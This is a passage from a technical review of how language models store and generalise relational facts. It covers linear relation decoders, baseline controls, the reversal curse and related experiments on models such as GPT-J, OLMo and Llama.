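The table shows the results expected from four kinds of storage. The lookup system has a separate entry for each comparison. The similarity system has the same entries, but towns with overlapping vectors partly share them. The property-level system holds only each town's province and the order of the provinces. The full concept-level system holds each town's position from north to south.

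| Version | Lookup | Similarity | Property-level | Full concept-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New wording | Right | Right | Right if the provinces differ | Right |
| 80 held-out pairs | About 40 right, by guessing | More than 40 if similar vectors belong to nearby towns | About 70 right | 80 right |
| Reversed fact | A guess, unless stored both ways | Usually a guess | Right if the provinces differ | Right |
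| Chain of two facts | Right if it can link two lookups | Right if it can link two lookups | Right if it can find the twin town and the provinces differ | Right if it can find the twin town |
| New town | A guess | Depends on which known town it resembles | Right for other provinces, if the facts reveal Elsby's own | Right except for towns between Arlen and Brask |
| Held-out relation | A guess | A guess | Right if it links day length to latitude and the provinces differ | Right if it links day length to latitude |

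A model could get most of the 80 held-out pairs right using only province labels, which are like the categories in the argument from model size, such as vehicles and kitchenware. The 20 pairs within a province are more informative, because a model with only province labels would get about ten of them right, while a model with positions would get them all. A model could also answer all 80 by chaining lookups, though asking for an immediate answer makes this less likely.

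The reversed version is easy for positions, because "north of" and "south of" describe the same order, but not necessarily for an arbitrary fact such as the name of Arlen's mayor. In the scheme that Ravfogel and colleagues analysed, Arlen's vector would include the mayor's code, so the model could get from the town to the mayor, but the mayor's vector need not contain anything about Arlen. A model could therefore fail on reversed facts even if it stores facts in descriptions of their subjects.

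### Hinton's family trees

Hinton (1986) reported an early test of this kind in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*. It used facts from two family trees of 12 people each, one English and one Italian. The trees had the same shape, so each English person had an Italian counterpart. Twelve relations, such as father, wife, aunt and nephew, gave 104 triples, counting a question with two right answers only once.

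The network's input was a person and a relation, and its target output was the related person. Each person had a separate input unit, so the input did not indicate which people were similar. The input fed into six units for the person and six for the relation, then into layers of 12 and six units, and finally into 24 output units, one for each possible answer.

Hinton trained the network on 100 triples and tested it on the other four, in two runs with different random starting weights. The network got all four right in one run and three in the other. Simple association would have favoured wrong answers, because the person in each test question had appeared in training with other answers but never with the correct one.

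Some of the six units for people learned to represent useful properties. One mainly distinguished English from Italian people, another encoded generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. The training data did not label any of these properties. None of the six units encoded sex, probably because each of the 12 relations already determines the sex of the answer. In every test case, the network also slightly activated the correct person's counterpart in the other family, which suggests that it used a shared structure for both trees.

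Hinton explained the network's success with what he called micro-inferences. For example, if a person is old and the relation is "husband", the husband is probably old too. One such rule helps with many triples, but it works only if old people's vectors have something in common. It would fail with randomly chosen vectors, as in lookup storage.

Seven correct answers out of eight is far better than chance when there are 24 people to choose from, but the test was very small and withheld less than 4% of the facts. The design may also have encouraged the network to learn shared properties, since information about all 24 people had to pass through six units and Hinton used weight decay to make the network easier to interpret.

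### Relations as matrices

Paccanaro and Hinton (2000), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding*, gave each concept a vector and each relation a matrix. Multiplying the subject's vector *a* by the relation's matrix R should give a result close to the object's vector *b*. Training adjusts all the vectors and matrices to increase

exp(−‖R*a* − *b*‖²) / Σ exp(−‖R*a* − *v*‖²)

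where the sum runs over the vectors *v* of all the concepts. The top of the fraction rewards a result close to the right answer, and the bottom penalises closeness to other concepts. Without the bottom part, the system could reduce every distance to zero by shrinking all its vectors to nothing.

One task used the numbers 0 to 9 and the addition or subtraction of up to 4, wrapping around between 9 and 0. A hand-made solution places the numbers around a circle at 36-degree intervals. The number 4 is at 144 degrees, and adding 3 rotates it by 108 degrees to 252 degrees, the position of 7. After training on 70 of the 90 possible triples, the system answered all the withheld questions correctly. It had also arranged the numbers in a circle. Their order was different, but the system's matrices were still rotations by approximate multiples of 36 degrees.

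The family trees give 112 triples if each of Colin's two aunts counts separately. The system got all 12 withheld triples right with only three coordinates per person. It could name both of Colin's aunts when neither fact was in the training data. Paccanaro and Hinton say that earlier networks, including Hinton's, typically made one or two errors when only four triples were withheld.

They also tested new concepts and new relations. They trained a system on the numbers 1 to 15 but left out every fact about 10. The other numbers formed a spiral with a gap where 10 should have been. The single fact that 10 + 1 = 11 was enough to place 10 in the gap, and the system could then answer every other question about it. Learning a new relation, subtracting 2, took four examples when the whole system could readjust and six when only the new matrix could change. It makes sense that a relation needs more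 examples than a concept, because a relation's matrix contains four numbers and a concept's vector only two.

The choice of facts matters as well as their number. In a real family tree of 49 people, Paccanaro and Hinton left out one man entirely and then added a single fact about him. The system placed him correctly when the fact named his wife, but made five errors when it named a nephew, because a nephew's uncle could be a brother of either parent or the husband of a parent's sister.

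This method builds in concept-level encoding, since it has no separate place to store individual triples. Its success shows that a few facts can be enough to determine a useful description, but not that a network with room for a lookup table would learn one. The method needs examples of a relation to learn its matrix, so it cannot handle a wholly held-out relation. Later researchers fitted similar matrices to pretrained language models and tried to predict the matrices for new relations.

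### Changed stories and unseen combinations

In *The relational processing limits of classic and contemporary neural network models*, Puebla, Martin and Doumas (2019) trained two networks to answer questions about short stories. They trained Story Gestalt, a design from 1992, on a million stories, and a network with the design behind Google's 2016 translation system on 500,000. Every answer was in the story, so the networks only had to repeat the relevant statement.

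Both networks did well on stories like those in training but had trouble when the statistics changed. In the training stories, expensive restaurants were always far away. Both networks did poorly when asked about the distance in a test story where an expensive restaurant was nearby. Changing the order of the statements also reduced their accuracy, especially for the newer network. Two characters, Lois and Albert, had appeared in training but never in restaurant stories. The older network replaced them with characters who had appeared in restaurant stories, while the newer one named them correctly.

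Puebla and colleagues concluded that the networks did not represent roles, such as the person who pays, separately from whoever fills them. A simpler explanation for the restaurant question is that price predicted distance perfectly in training, so a network could fit the data equally well by repeating the stated distance or by inferring it from the price. The result shows which of these the networks learned, but the training data included no cases where the inference failed.

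*Compositional Generalization with Grounded Language Models* (Wold, Simon and colleagues, 2024) tested grounded language models on new combinations of relations. A grounded language model takes facts from an outside source, in this case a graph of an invented university with about 685 people, courses and other items. The researchers joined BERT, an early language model, to a second network that processed the graph. The questions had yes or no answers and chained two to four relations. For example, a question with three relations was whether one given professor teaches a course taken by a student whom another given professor supervises.

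The table shows the range of accuracy across four ways of joining the two networks. Guessing would score 50%.

| Relations in the chain | Same combinations in training and test | Test combinations withheld from training |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 92–98% | 54–64% |
| Three | 71–85% | 57–76% |
| Four | 62–69% | 62–65% |

Models trained on chains of three and four relations also scored only 60% to 64% on chains of two. Wold and colleagues concluded that the models memorise whole combinations instead of learning the individual relations and how to join them. The large drop for two relations supports this, because there were only 23 such combinations, with about 1,000 examples each on average. But most scores on withheld combinations were clearly above 50%, so the models must have transferred something from training. Wold and colleagues also say that too few training examples could explain some of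 the failures.

### Controls for common answers and revealing names

Suppose a researcher withholds the native languages of 100 people. Sixty speak French, and the other 40 are divided equally among eight languages. A model that always answers "French" has learned nothing about any individual, but it may seem to generalise because it scores 60%, while picking one of the nine languages at random would score 11%. Another model might also score 60% by getting 40 of the French speakers and 20 of the others right. Those 20 correct answers are evidence that it can distinguish between people. Researchers should therefore compare a model with a majority baseline, which always gives the most common answer, and separately report accuracy on the cases where that answer is wrong.

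The proportion of French speakers in this example is realistic. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, found that French was the answer for 60% of the native-language facts they studied, and Antarctica for 72% of the facts about continents. They examined methods that tune a prompt on some facts and use it to retrieve other facts from BERT. Prompts tuned with two of these methods led BERT to place Snowdon, a mountain in Wales, in Antarctica.

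The same baseline matters for linear relation decoders. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues, 2025) reports an average accuracy of 42% on held-out pairs from 79 relations, against 30% for the majority baseline. The decoders beat the baseline on 49 relations and matched it on eight, so they did worse on the other 22. Ravfogel and colleagues avoided the problem in their artificial data by giving every subject a different answer within each relation.

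A subject's name can also reveal the answer. Zhong and colleagues trained a simple program to link the words in subjects' names with answers. It named the right manufacturer for 62.0% of products, compared with 8.9% for always guessing the most common one, by learning associations such as BMW with the BMW M Coupe. BERT's accuracy with their best prompts fell from 48.6% to 38.4% when they used a version of the test without names that reveal the answer.

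Invented names work as a control only if they contain no clues about the person. An Italian-sounding name may lead a model to guess that a person was born in Rome, so researchers should assign names at random. Hinton's use of a separate input unit for each person had the same effect.

### Random vectors

A classifier can score above chance even when its input contains no information. *Probing with Noise* (2022) therefore recommends training a probe on random vectors to measure how well it does from the frequencies of the answers alone. The paper repeats each of its measurements 50 times and recommends that others also repeat theirs, because results vary from run to run. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes a related measure called selectivity, which is a probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on random ones.

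Zhong and colleagues applied the same idea to whole models. They made two versions of BERT, one with random embeddings and one with all its parameters random, and fine-tuned both on known facts. Between them, these two models and the program that used names predicted 10,546 of the 34,039 test facts. With the best tuned prompts, the original BERT got 75.6% of these facts right and 33.0% of the rest. The 33.0% is better evidence of what BERT had already learned, although some of those facts may follow patterns that all three controls missed.

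Christ and colleagues used random vectors to represent relations such as "plus 6" and "minus 3". Their system still memorised the training examples perfectly, but its accuracy on held-out pairs dropped sharply. The system could therefore memorise the examples without meaningful relation vectors, but it needed such vectors to generalise.

### Frequency and leakage

If the withheld facts concern rarer things than the trained ones, a model may fail because it has learned little about those things. Wold and colleagues found that accuracy on chains of three relations was higher for combinations that were more common in training. A fair comparison therefore matches trained and withheld facts by how often their subjects, objects and relations occur.

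Yes-or-no questions need a similar balance. For every combination of relations, Wold and colleagues wrote equal numbers of "yes" and "no" questions. The "no" questions used the same types of item as the "yes" questions, but a different chain of relations joined the items. A network given the graph without the question scored between 49% and 51%, so the graph alone did not reveal the answers.

Leakage, where a model has already learned a supposedly withheld fact, is hard to rule out for real facts. Researchers often take test facts from the database Wikidata, for example, and much of the same information is in Wikipedia, a common source of training text. Invented facts solve this problem, but they can test only what a model learns during the experiment, not what it learned from ordinary text.

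A withheld fact can also be easy to infer from the training facts. If a researcher withholds (Colin, aunt, Jennifer) but trains the model on (Jennifer, nephew, Colin), the model may only need to reverse the training fact. Puebla and colleagues add that withholding facts at random usually leaves examples of most things in most roles in the training data, so the model only has to fill small gaps between known cases. A more demanding test on the island would withhold every comparison between two whole provinces.

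### Answers judged by their first token

Many experiments check only the first token of an answer, which can make unrelated relations look alike. Christ and colleagues found that a decoder trained to give the first letter of a word also scored well on superlatives, probably because many superlatives begin with the same token as the basic adjective. For theorems named after mathematicians, a decoder could often succeed just by copying part of the theorem's name.

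A first token may also fit several answers, as "New" does for New York and New Delhi. LAMA, the collection of facts that Zhong and colleagues used, avoids this by including only single-token answers, but that excludes many names. Checking the whole answer keeps those names in the test. Questions that contain their own answers are left out so that a model can't succeed by copying.

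## Linear relation decoders on unseen pairs and unseen relations

Paccanaro and Hinton built a matrix for each relation into their system. Researchers can check whether such a matrix would also fit a relation in a language model, which has none built in. They fit a linear relation decoder to a few facts of one kind, such as which instruments some musicians play, and apply it to other musicians. If it gives the right instruments, the model probably holds this information in a similar form for all the musicians.

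The other musicians are new to the decoder but probably not to the model, as with the linear maps that Ravfogel and colleagues fitted. Most of these experiments therefore provide little evidence about relationships missing from the model's training data.

### Fitting a decoder to eight examples

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, developed the method that later studies build on. They worked mainly with GPT-J. Let *s* be the hidden state at the subject's last token in one of the earlier or middle layers, and *o* the final hidden state from which the model predicts the next token. The model computes *o* from *s* through many non-linear layers, but near any particular *s* a linear function approximates this computation, just as a tangent approximates a curve near one point. The slope of this function is a matrix called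 the Jacobian, which gives the change in each coordinate of *o* for a small change in each coordinate of *s*.

The method has five steps:

1. Choose eight facts, such as (Miles Davis, plays the instrument, trumpet).
2. For each fact, write a prompt that gives the other seven as examples and ends with an unfinished sentence about the subject, such as "Miles Davis plays the".
3. Run the model, record *s* and *o*, and calculate the Jacobian J at *s*.
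4. Average the eight Jacobians to get a matrix W, and average the eight values of *o* − J*s* to get an offset *b*.
5. For a new subject with hidden state *s*, calculate β W*s* + *b* and convert the result into a token with the model's own output layer.

The constant β is needed because W underestimates how much the output changes from one subject to another. On average, the decoders for GPT-J gave the same answer as the model 43% of the time with β = 1 and 59% of the time with β = 2.25.

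The matrix comes from the model's behaviour around eight subjects, and the correct answers are used only in the prompts. An ordinary linear regression from *s* to *o*, fitted to eight examples, did worse.

### Results for 47 relations

Hernandez and colleagues collected about 11,000 facts covering 47 relations. Twenty-six of the relations were factual, eight concerned common sense, six were linguistic (such as past tenses) and seven were stereotypes (such as the gender people associate with an occupation). They tested the decoders only on the roughly 5,500 facts that GPT-J got right. They defined faithfulness as the share of new subjects for which the decoder's first token matches GPT-J's.

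They also used the decoders to change GPT-J's answers. To make it answer "guitar" for Miles Davis, they took the final state *o*′ from a prompt about a guitarist, Cat Stevens, and ran the decoder backwards:

*s* ← *s* + W†(*o*′ − *o*)

Here W† is an approximate inverse of W that leaves out its weakest directions. The edit succeeds if GPT-J's top prediction becomes "guitar". The paper calls the success rate "causality".

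| Relation | Different answers in the data | Faithfulness | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective to comparative | 57 | 98% | 94% |
| Country to largest city | 24 | 92% | 99% |
| Country to capital | 24 | 88% | 99% |
| Athlete to sport | 5 | 76% | 94% |
| Country to currency | 23 | 58% | 98% |
| Star to constellation | 31 | 41% | 27% |
| Landmark to country | 91 | 36% | 68% |
| Company to headquarters | 163 | 21% | 49% |
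| Person to father | 968 | 7% | 28% |
| Company to chief executive | 287 | 6% | 31% |

Faithfulness was above 60% for almost half of the relations. It was lowest where the answers were names of people or companies, and Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there may be too many such names for a model to encode linearly in a single layer. But the number of answers cannot be the whole explanation, because faithfulness was 98% for comparatives, which have 57 different answers, and 15% for the evolved forms of Pokémon, which have 44.

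### How often the training text mentions the pair

In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) looked for an explanation in the training data. They studied 24 of the factual relations in GPT-J and two sizes of OLMo, whose training text is public. They searched about 2 trillion tokens of that text and counted how often each subject appeared in the same sequence as its object. They repeated the measurements on versions of OLMo saved at eight points during training.

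The more often subjects and objects appeared together, the better the edits worked (*r* = 0.82). The correlation was weaker with the frequency of the subjects alone (0.66) or the objects alone (0.59). Edits succeeded more than 90% of the time, on average, once the pairs in a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times each in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. How early in training a model reached that number made no difference.

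Merullo and colleagues did not retrain any models with altered text, so they draw no causal conclusion. Rohweder and colleagues also found a weaker link in the newer OLMo-3-7B. The rank correlation between faithfulness and the number of documents mentioning both subject and object was 0.46, compared with 0.57 for the object alone. The two studies used different counting methods and measures of success, so their figures are not directly comparable.

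Some of Rohweder and colleagues' other results suggest that frequency matters within a single relation. They tested a decoder for capitals on 22 countries whose capitals OLMo-3-7B could name. The decoder was right for seven of the nine countries in Hernandez and colleagues' dataset, but for only five of the 13 others, which texts mention less often.

This limits how much the best results can support the argument from model size, which depends on relationships that the training text never states. A model trained on text in which "France" and "Paris" appear together thousands of times could easily have stored the capital as a separate fact.

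### Compressing the matrices

Each decoder matrix for GPT-J has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, so the 47 matrices contain about 788 million numbers. Christ and colleagues replaced them with a much smaller system, called a tensor network, which produces a matrix when given a vector for a relation. In the simpler of their two designs, the matrix for a relation is

W = A(*c*₁M₁ + *c*₂M₂ + … + *c*ₖMₖ)B

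B reduces the subject's 4,096 coordinates to a smaller number, and A expands the result back to 4,096. All the relations share A, B and the small matrices M₁ to Mₖ. Only the weights *c* differ, and the system calculates them from the relation's vector. With 100 reduced coordinates and eight small matrices, A and B contain 409,600 numbers each, the small matrices contain 80,000 in total, and calculating the weights requires another 32,768. The total is about 932,000 numbers, or roughly one for every 850 in the original matrices.

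Networks with fewer than a million parameters gave the true answer more often than the original decoders, which were right 41% of the time on average. That figure is lower than Hernandez and colleagues' 59%, which measures agreement with GPT-J on facts that GPT-J gets right. The networks had an advantage because Christ and colleagues trained them directly on the true answers, whereas each original decoder used only eight examples. The result shows that a small system can do the job of the 47 matrices, but it doesn't show that the system contains a compressed copy of them. On held-out pairs, the small system matched or beat the majority baseline for 34 of the 47 relations.

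Overlap in meaning explains only part of this compression. The 47 relations are mostly unlike each other, yet the shared system also did better than separate compressed matrices for each relation. Christ and colleagues infer that the matrices share some further structure, but they do not identify it.

### Properties that several relations share

Applying each decoder to the subjects of every other relation gives better evidence of overlap. Christ and colleagues did this with 79 relations, including many added because they seemed related. Most decoders failed outside their own relation, but within some groups the decoders were largely interchangeable. In one group the answer was always a country, and the subjects included landmarks, cities and languages. In another, the answer was the opposite of a word. Similar groups appeared in Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-NeoX-20B.

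Suppose a linear decoder fitted to landmarks gives France for the Eiffel Tower. A decoder that represented the relation between a landmark and its location should fail on languages. If this one also works for languages, it is probably extracting a country property that the vectors for landmarks and languages encode in the same way (property-level encoding). Christ and colleagues therefore describe linear decoders as extracting properties rather than representing particular relations.

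The evidence is stronger for some properties than for others. Decoders for the genders associated with occupations, university degrees and personal characteristics scored about 65% on each other's subjects. That is not much when the only possible answers are "man" and "woman", since always giving the same answer could score 50% or more. The relations also did not always group as the researchers expected. Those they had grouped under age had nothing in common, and those concerning gender split into two groups, one for social roles and the other for people's names.

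Rohweder and colleagues tested which part of a decoder represents the relation. A decoder adds an offset, which is the same for every subject, to a subject term, β W*s*. The researchers swapped these parts between the decoders for capitals and largest cities, using the 22 countries mentioned above, where the capital is not the largest city, as in Australia. The complete decoder for capitals got 12 of the 22 right, and it still got 12 with the subject term from the largest-city decoder. The offset alone got none. Putting the subject term from the capital decoder into the largest-city decoder reduced the number of correct largest cities from 12 to eight.

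The subject term seems mostly to identify the country, and the offset to determine which kind of fact about it the decoder returns. This fits the finding that related decoders are interchangeable, but it qualifies the conclusion that decoders extract only properties. A decoder that could extract only the property "a city in Australia" could not distinguish Canberra from Sydney.

### Held-out relations

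Christ and colleagues also tested whether their system could produce a decoder for a relation it had not been trained on. They trained it on about three quarters of the 79 relations, then gave it the vectors for the other 20. Its decoders beat the majority baseline for 15 of these relations. For 12, they even beat decoders fitted to the relation's own examples with Hernandez and colleagues' method.

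However, the system succeeded only when it had trained on a relation so similar that the two decoders were practically interchangeable. For instance, a matrix that finds the opposites of adjectives may also work for nouns. The system then only has to select an existing decoder rather than construct a new one. Adding a non-linear network to process the relation vectors did not help much.

Arithmetic gave a very different result. Christ and colleagues used 50 relations such as "plus 6" and "minus 13", with numbers and answers from 0 to 200, and again withheld about a quarter of the relations. Over three runs, the decoders for the withheld relations averaged 96% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 3.1 percentage points.

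Reusing a similar decoder cannot explain this, because a perfect decoder for "plus 5" would get every "plus 6" question wrong. The system must have learned how the matrices change as the number changes. This was easier because the relations included every addition from 0 to 19 and every subtraction from 1 to 20, so most withheld relations had close neighbours on both sides. Christ and colleagues suggest that the same approach would work for ordinary relations only if they were covered as densely and their matrices varied as regularly.

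The system also depended on GPT-J's vectors for the numbers. When the researchers replaced them with random vectors, small versions of the system could not even memorise the training answers. But the added system, not GPT-J, generalised to the withheld relations. GPT-J's training data almost certainly included examples of adding 6, so the experiment does not test whether a language model can handle a relation absent from its training.

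### Predicting which decoders will work

Rohweder and colleagues found that the subject's vector predicts fairly well whether a decoder will succeed, even without any information about the relation. They put each subject into the neutral prompt "… is known for" and averaged the model's Jacobians at other subjects of the same type, such as other countries. They then applied this average to the difference between the subject's hidden state and those of the other subjects. This readout, which they called an entity lens, ranked every token in the vocabulary, and they checked where the model's answer to a specific question ranked.

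Under this prompt, a country's capital typically ranked about seventh, while the first token of a person's father's name ranked about 5,000th. This fits the decoders' success with capitals (87.5%) and failure with fathers (7.5%). Across 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B, the rank correlation between the lens score and faithfulness was 0.74. It rose to 0.78 when the researchers controlled for how many subjects share each answer and how common the answer tokens are.

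Rohweder and colleagues argue that linear decoders work when the answer is already prominent in what the model associates with the subject. Few people are known for who their father is, so this could explain why the decoders fail on that relation, even if the model doesn't store it in any special way. As they acknowledge, the result is a correlation, and it does not show that a linear decoder uses the same information as the lens.

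The correlation was also weaker in the other six models, ranging from 0.43 to 0.69. In Qwen3 8B it varied between 0.24 and 0.73 depending on the wording of the neutral prompt, and a simpler method that converts the subject's hidden state directly into tokens predicted faithfulness better. The evidence is therefore stronger for the idea that the subject's vector matters than for this way of reading it.

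Individual facts were much harder to predict than whole relations. Within a relation, the median correlation between the two measures was only 0.24. One reason is that the model sometimes associates a name with something else. For an actor named Rolf Thommessen, the top token was a fragment of "whistleblower", probably because the law firm Thommessen is known for whistleblowing work. Another reason is that the tests check only the first token. When asked which university a person attended, the model answered "University" for 54 of 91 people, and a decoder can match that without identifying any university. In two relations with years as answers, faithfulness was initially 100% because the outputs of both the model and the decoder began with a space. Without a correction for this, the overall correlation would have been 0.42.

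### Answers about invented subjects

If a model has a general procedure for finding a landmark's country, it might apply that procedure to a landmark that does not exist. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) invented 200 subjects for each of 15 relations and asked four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters about them. A search of Wikipedia and Wikidata found possible matches for only five of the 3,000 names. The right response was to admit ignorance, but a model might say that the invented Tedoso Hall is in the United States.

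To measure how linear each relation was, Lu and colleagues fitted a matrix and an offset to real subject-object pairs. They then used held-out real pairs to compare the directions of the predicted vector and the subject's vector with that of the object's vector, and calculated how much closer the prediction was. The models invented answers more often for the more linear relations, with correlations from 0.58 to 0.84. The same pattern appeared in models with 24 billion and 123 billion parameters.

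A second test used real subjects. The more linear the relation, the more often the models' wrong answers were of the right type, such as a real country in reply to a question about a country (*r* from 0.75 to 0.82). For less linear relations, the models more often made up a name. Lu and colleagues think that linear relations give a model an easy way to produce a plausible answer, which makes it harder for the model to detect that it lacks the correct one.

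Both results are correlations across only 15 relations and could have other explanations. For example, a model can easily guess a continent, because there are few and some are much likelier than others, but it has no good way to guess the father of an unknown person. Lu and colleagues' controls for the range of answers reduce but do not eliminate this problem. They also could not measure how often each relation appeared in the training data. Most importantly, they did not alter the models' hidden states or test whether the fitted matrices, when applied to the invented subjects, would predict the models' made-up answers.

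If the explanation is right, the procedure that lets a model supply a missing fact would also make it answer when it has no information about the subject. Relation-generalisation tests therefore need the majority baseline even when the model's confidence is high.

### Synonyms, opposites and categories

Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, trained linear probes to predict the relation between two words rather than an object. The probes sorted word pairs into five classes: synonyms, antonyms, hypernyms (a more general term, as "animal" is for "dog"), hyponyms (a more specific term, as "beagle" is for "dog") and unrelated words. The prompts were neutral, such as "Consider A and B together", and no word appeared in both the training and test sets.

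The table shows the best accuracy in any layer. Guessing would score 20%.

| Relation | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 68% | 73% | 98% |
| Hyponyms | 58% | 64% | 84% |
| Hypernyms | 54% | 56% | 75% |
| Synonyms | 49% | 54% | 74% |

Diera and Scherp then tested whether the probes could detect the direction of a relation by reversing the words in the hypernym and hyponym pairs, which turns one relation into the other. In Llama, accuracy fell from 88% to 81% for pairs that were originally hypernyms, but from 89% to 65% for those that were originally hyponyms. If the vectors fully described each word's place in the hierarchy, a probe should have done about equally well in both directions.

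The interventions used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden state into a small number of active features from a large set. In Llama, the 256 features with the most weight in a probe were selected for each relation. Adding these features to pairs of unrelated words raised the share of pairs that the probe assigned to the chosen relation by 66 to 79 percentage points. Removing them from genuine examples caused the probe to stop predicting the correct relation in 24% of cases for synonyms, 35% for hypernyms, 41% for hyponyms and 62% for antonyms. Randomly chosen features had less than a tenth of the effect. In the two smaller models, even the selected features had weak or unstable effects.

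Diera and Scherp conclude that Llama encodes hypernymy redundantly across many features, but hyponymy in a more compact set. The difference between 35% and 41% is small, but removing the features reduced the probe's preference for the correct relation about five times as much for hyponyms as for hypernyms.

These interventions provide less evidence about the model than the edits to GPT-J do. Diera and Scherp measured changes in the probe's classification, not in Llama's output text, so they did not test whether Llama itself uses these features.

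### The decoder and the model's own computation

Editing the subject's vector changed GPT-J's answer, which is evidence that the model uses the information in that vector. The edits do not show that the model multiplies the vector by anything like W. An edit is meant to make Miles Davis's vector resemble Cat Stevens's in the relevant respects, and it can succeed even if the decoder poorly describes the steps that follow. For currencies, the decoder matched GPT-J's answer only 58% of the time, but the edits worked 98% of the time.

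A decoder can also find information that the model is not using. Hernandez and colleagues wrote prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then had GPT-J complete the same sentence. GPT-J gave the true answer 2% of the time, while a decoder applied to the vector for the last mention of the subject gave it 54% of the time.

A linear decoder's failure is just as hard to interpret. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of dozens of companies, but no linear method reproduced more than 6% of those answers. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars when given examples, but edits based on the decoder worked for only 44%. The models must reach these answers in a way that a single matrix at a single layer does not capture. They might use a non-linear procedure or combine information from several layers, and either would be compatible with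 both lookup storage and concept-level encoding.

Even a perfect decoder would not show how the information got into the subject's vector. When Hernandez and colleagues applied their method to the subject's embedding, before the first layer had processed it, the decoders did much worse. The early layers therefore add much of the information a decoder extracts, and they could do this by lookup. If they wrote each country's capital into the vector in a standard format, a decoder fitted to eight countries would work for all the others, even though the model had stored each capital separately.

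## Reversed, chained and newly introduced relations

A fitted decoder shows how a model arranges facts it has already learned. Researchers test whether the model can go beyond those facts by teaching it a new one and asking about its consequences, the simplest of which is the same fact in reverse.

### Reversed facts

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on made-up facts, such as that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time". In one set of 30 facts the person's name came first, and in another set of 30 the description came first. Each fact had 30 paraphrases in the same order. A third set of facts appeared in both orders, so that the model could learn that such facts are reversible.

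Given a description, the largest version of GPT-3 named the right person 96.7% of the time if the description had come before the name in training. If the name had come first, it never produced the right name. It also gave the right name no higher probability than a random name from the training data, so there was no sign of partial knowledge. A much larger dataset made no difference, and Llama-7B failed in the same way.

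The same asymmetry seems to affect real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, which gave Berglund and colleagues 1,573 pairs to test in reverse. Given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time, even though one right answer in ten attempts counted as a success. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name him as her son. The likely reason is that texts usually mention the celebrity first, but this can't be checked because GPT-4's training data is secret.

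Models can reverse a fact when the prompt contains it. They have therefore learned how to reverse a statement, but they do not apply this ability to facts stored in their parameters. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus linked this failure to a criticism of neural networks that Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made in 1988. They argued that anything able to understand *a* in relation to *b* should also understand *b* in relation to *a*. The success with prompts weakens Marcus's diagnosis, because it shows that the same models have the supposedly missing ability.

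The result is also weaker evidence for lookup storage than it may seem, because a model that stores facts in descriptions of their subjects, as in Ravfogel and colleagues' scheme, could fail in the same way. Comparisons are a better test, because a model that stores two items' positions in an order can use them to compare the items in either direction.

### A ranking of five chess players

Han and McClelland (2025) studied comparisons in *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't*. In their introductory example, a person told that "X is bigger than Jupiter" can work out that Jupiter is smaller than X and that X is larger than the Earth. Their experiment used a made-up ranking of five famous Americans, including Einstein and Elvis Presley, by skill at chess. People and models learned from true-or-false statements that compared only neighbours in the ranking and always named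 each pair in the same order.

The three models had 67 to 70 billion parameters. After fine-tuning, all three answered every training question correctly but scored at chance when the names came in the opposite order. Accuracy was intermediate for players one or two places further apart than neighbours. It was higher for the pair at the top and bottom of the ranking, but that pair is easier because the best player never loses a comparison in training and the worst never wins one. Every question about non-neighbours also required at least one reversal, so the intermediate scores do not separately measure the ability to chain facts.

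Of the 72 human participants, 54 learned the training items well enough to continue. They averaged about 90% on the test when Einstein ranked above Presley and 86% when he ranked below, compared with 79% and 73% for the models. Participants who said they had kept a ranked list in mind were faster and about ten percentage points more accurate than the others. When Han and McClelland put such a list in the prompt, Llama 3.1 70B answered almost perfectly.

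This is stronger evidence of lookup storage than the failure on invented film directors. The model could use a ranking, but fine-tuning did not lead it to form one. However, the training set had only eight sentences about the ranking, repeated 75 times, and a model can easily memorise eight answers. The experiments on new concepts got better results with larger and more varied sets of facts.

### Why reversal fails

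One proposed explanation is that the word "is" is ambiguous. For example, "Students are human" does not imply that all humans are students. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore defines the test by a relation and its proper inverse, such as "parent of" and "child of", instead of swapping the two names. But ambiguity cannot be the whole explanation, because models also fail on questions about parents and children and about who is better at chess.

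Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, found that the form of the input matters. They trained transformers from scratch on six pairs of inverse relations between made-up entities. For five eighths of the entities, the training data included every fact in both directions. For the rest, it included only one direction, and they tested the models on the other.

Ordinary transformers learned to reverse facts when each entity had its own embedding. Their mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the rank of the right answer) was between 0.81 and 0.98, where 1 means the right answer always came first. Even a single-layer model succeeded. Wang and Sun then gave each entity a two-token name, like a first name and a surname, with each token shared by ten entities. Accuracy on reversed facts fell to 0.0%, whatever the model's depth.

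They suggest two reasons. The first is that a model has no single vector for a person. It builds one vector in its lower layers when it reads a name and another in its upper layers when it is about to output the name, and nothing in training ties them together. The second is interference between similar names. Let *a* and *b* be the vectors that an MLP block produces for two people, and let α and β be the activations inside the block that produce them. If *g*ₐ and *g*_b are the gradients for the two vectors, one training step with learning rate η changes *a* by

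−η‖α‖² *g*ₐ − η(α · β) *g*_b

The second term comes from what the model is learning about the other person. It is zero only if the activations do not overlap, and shared names make them overlap.

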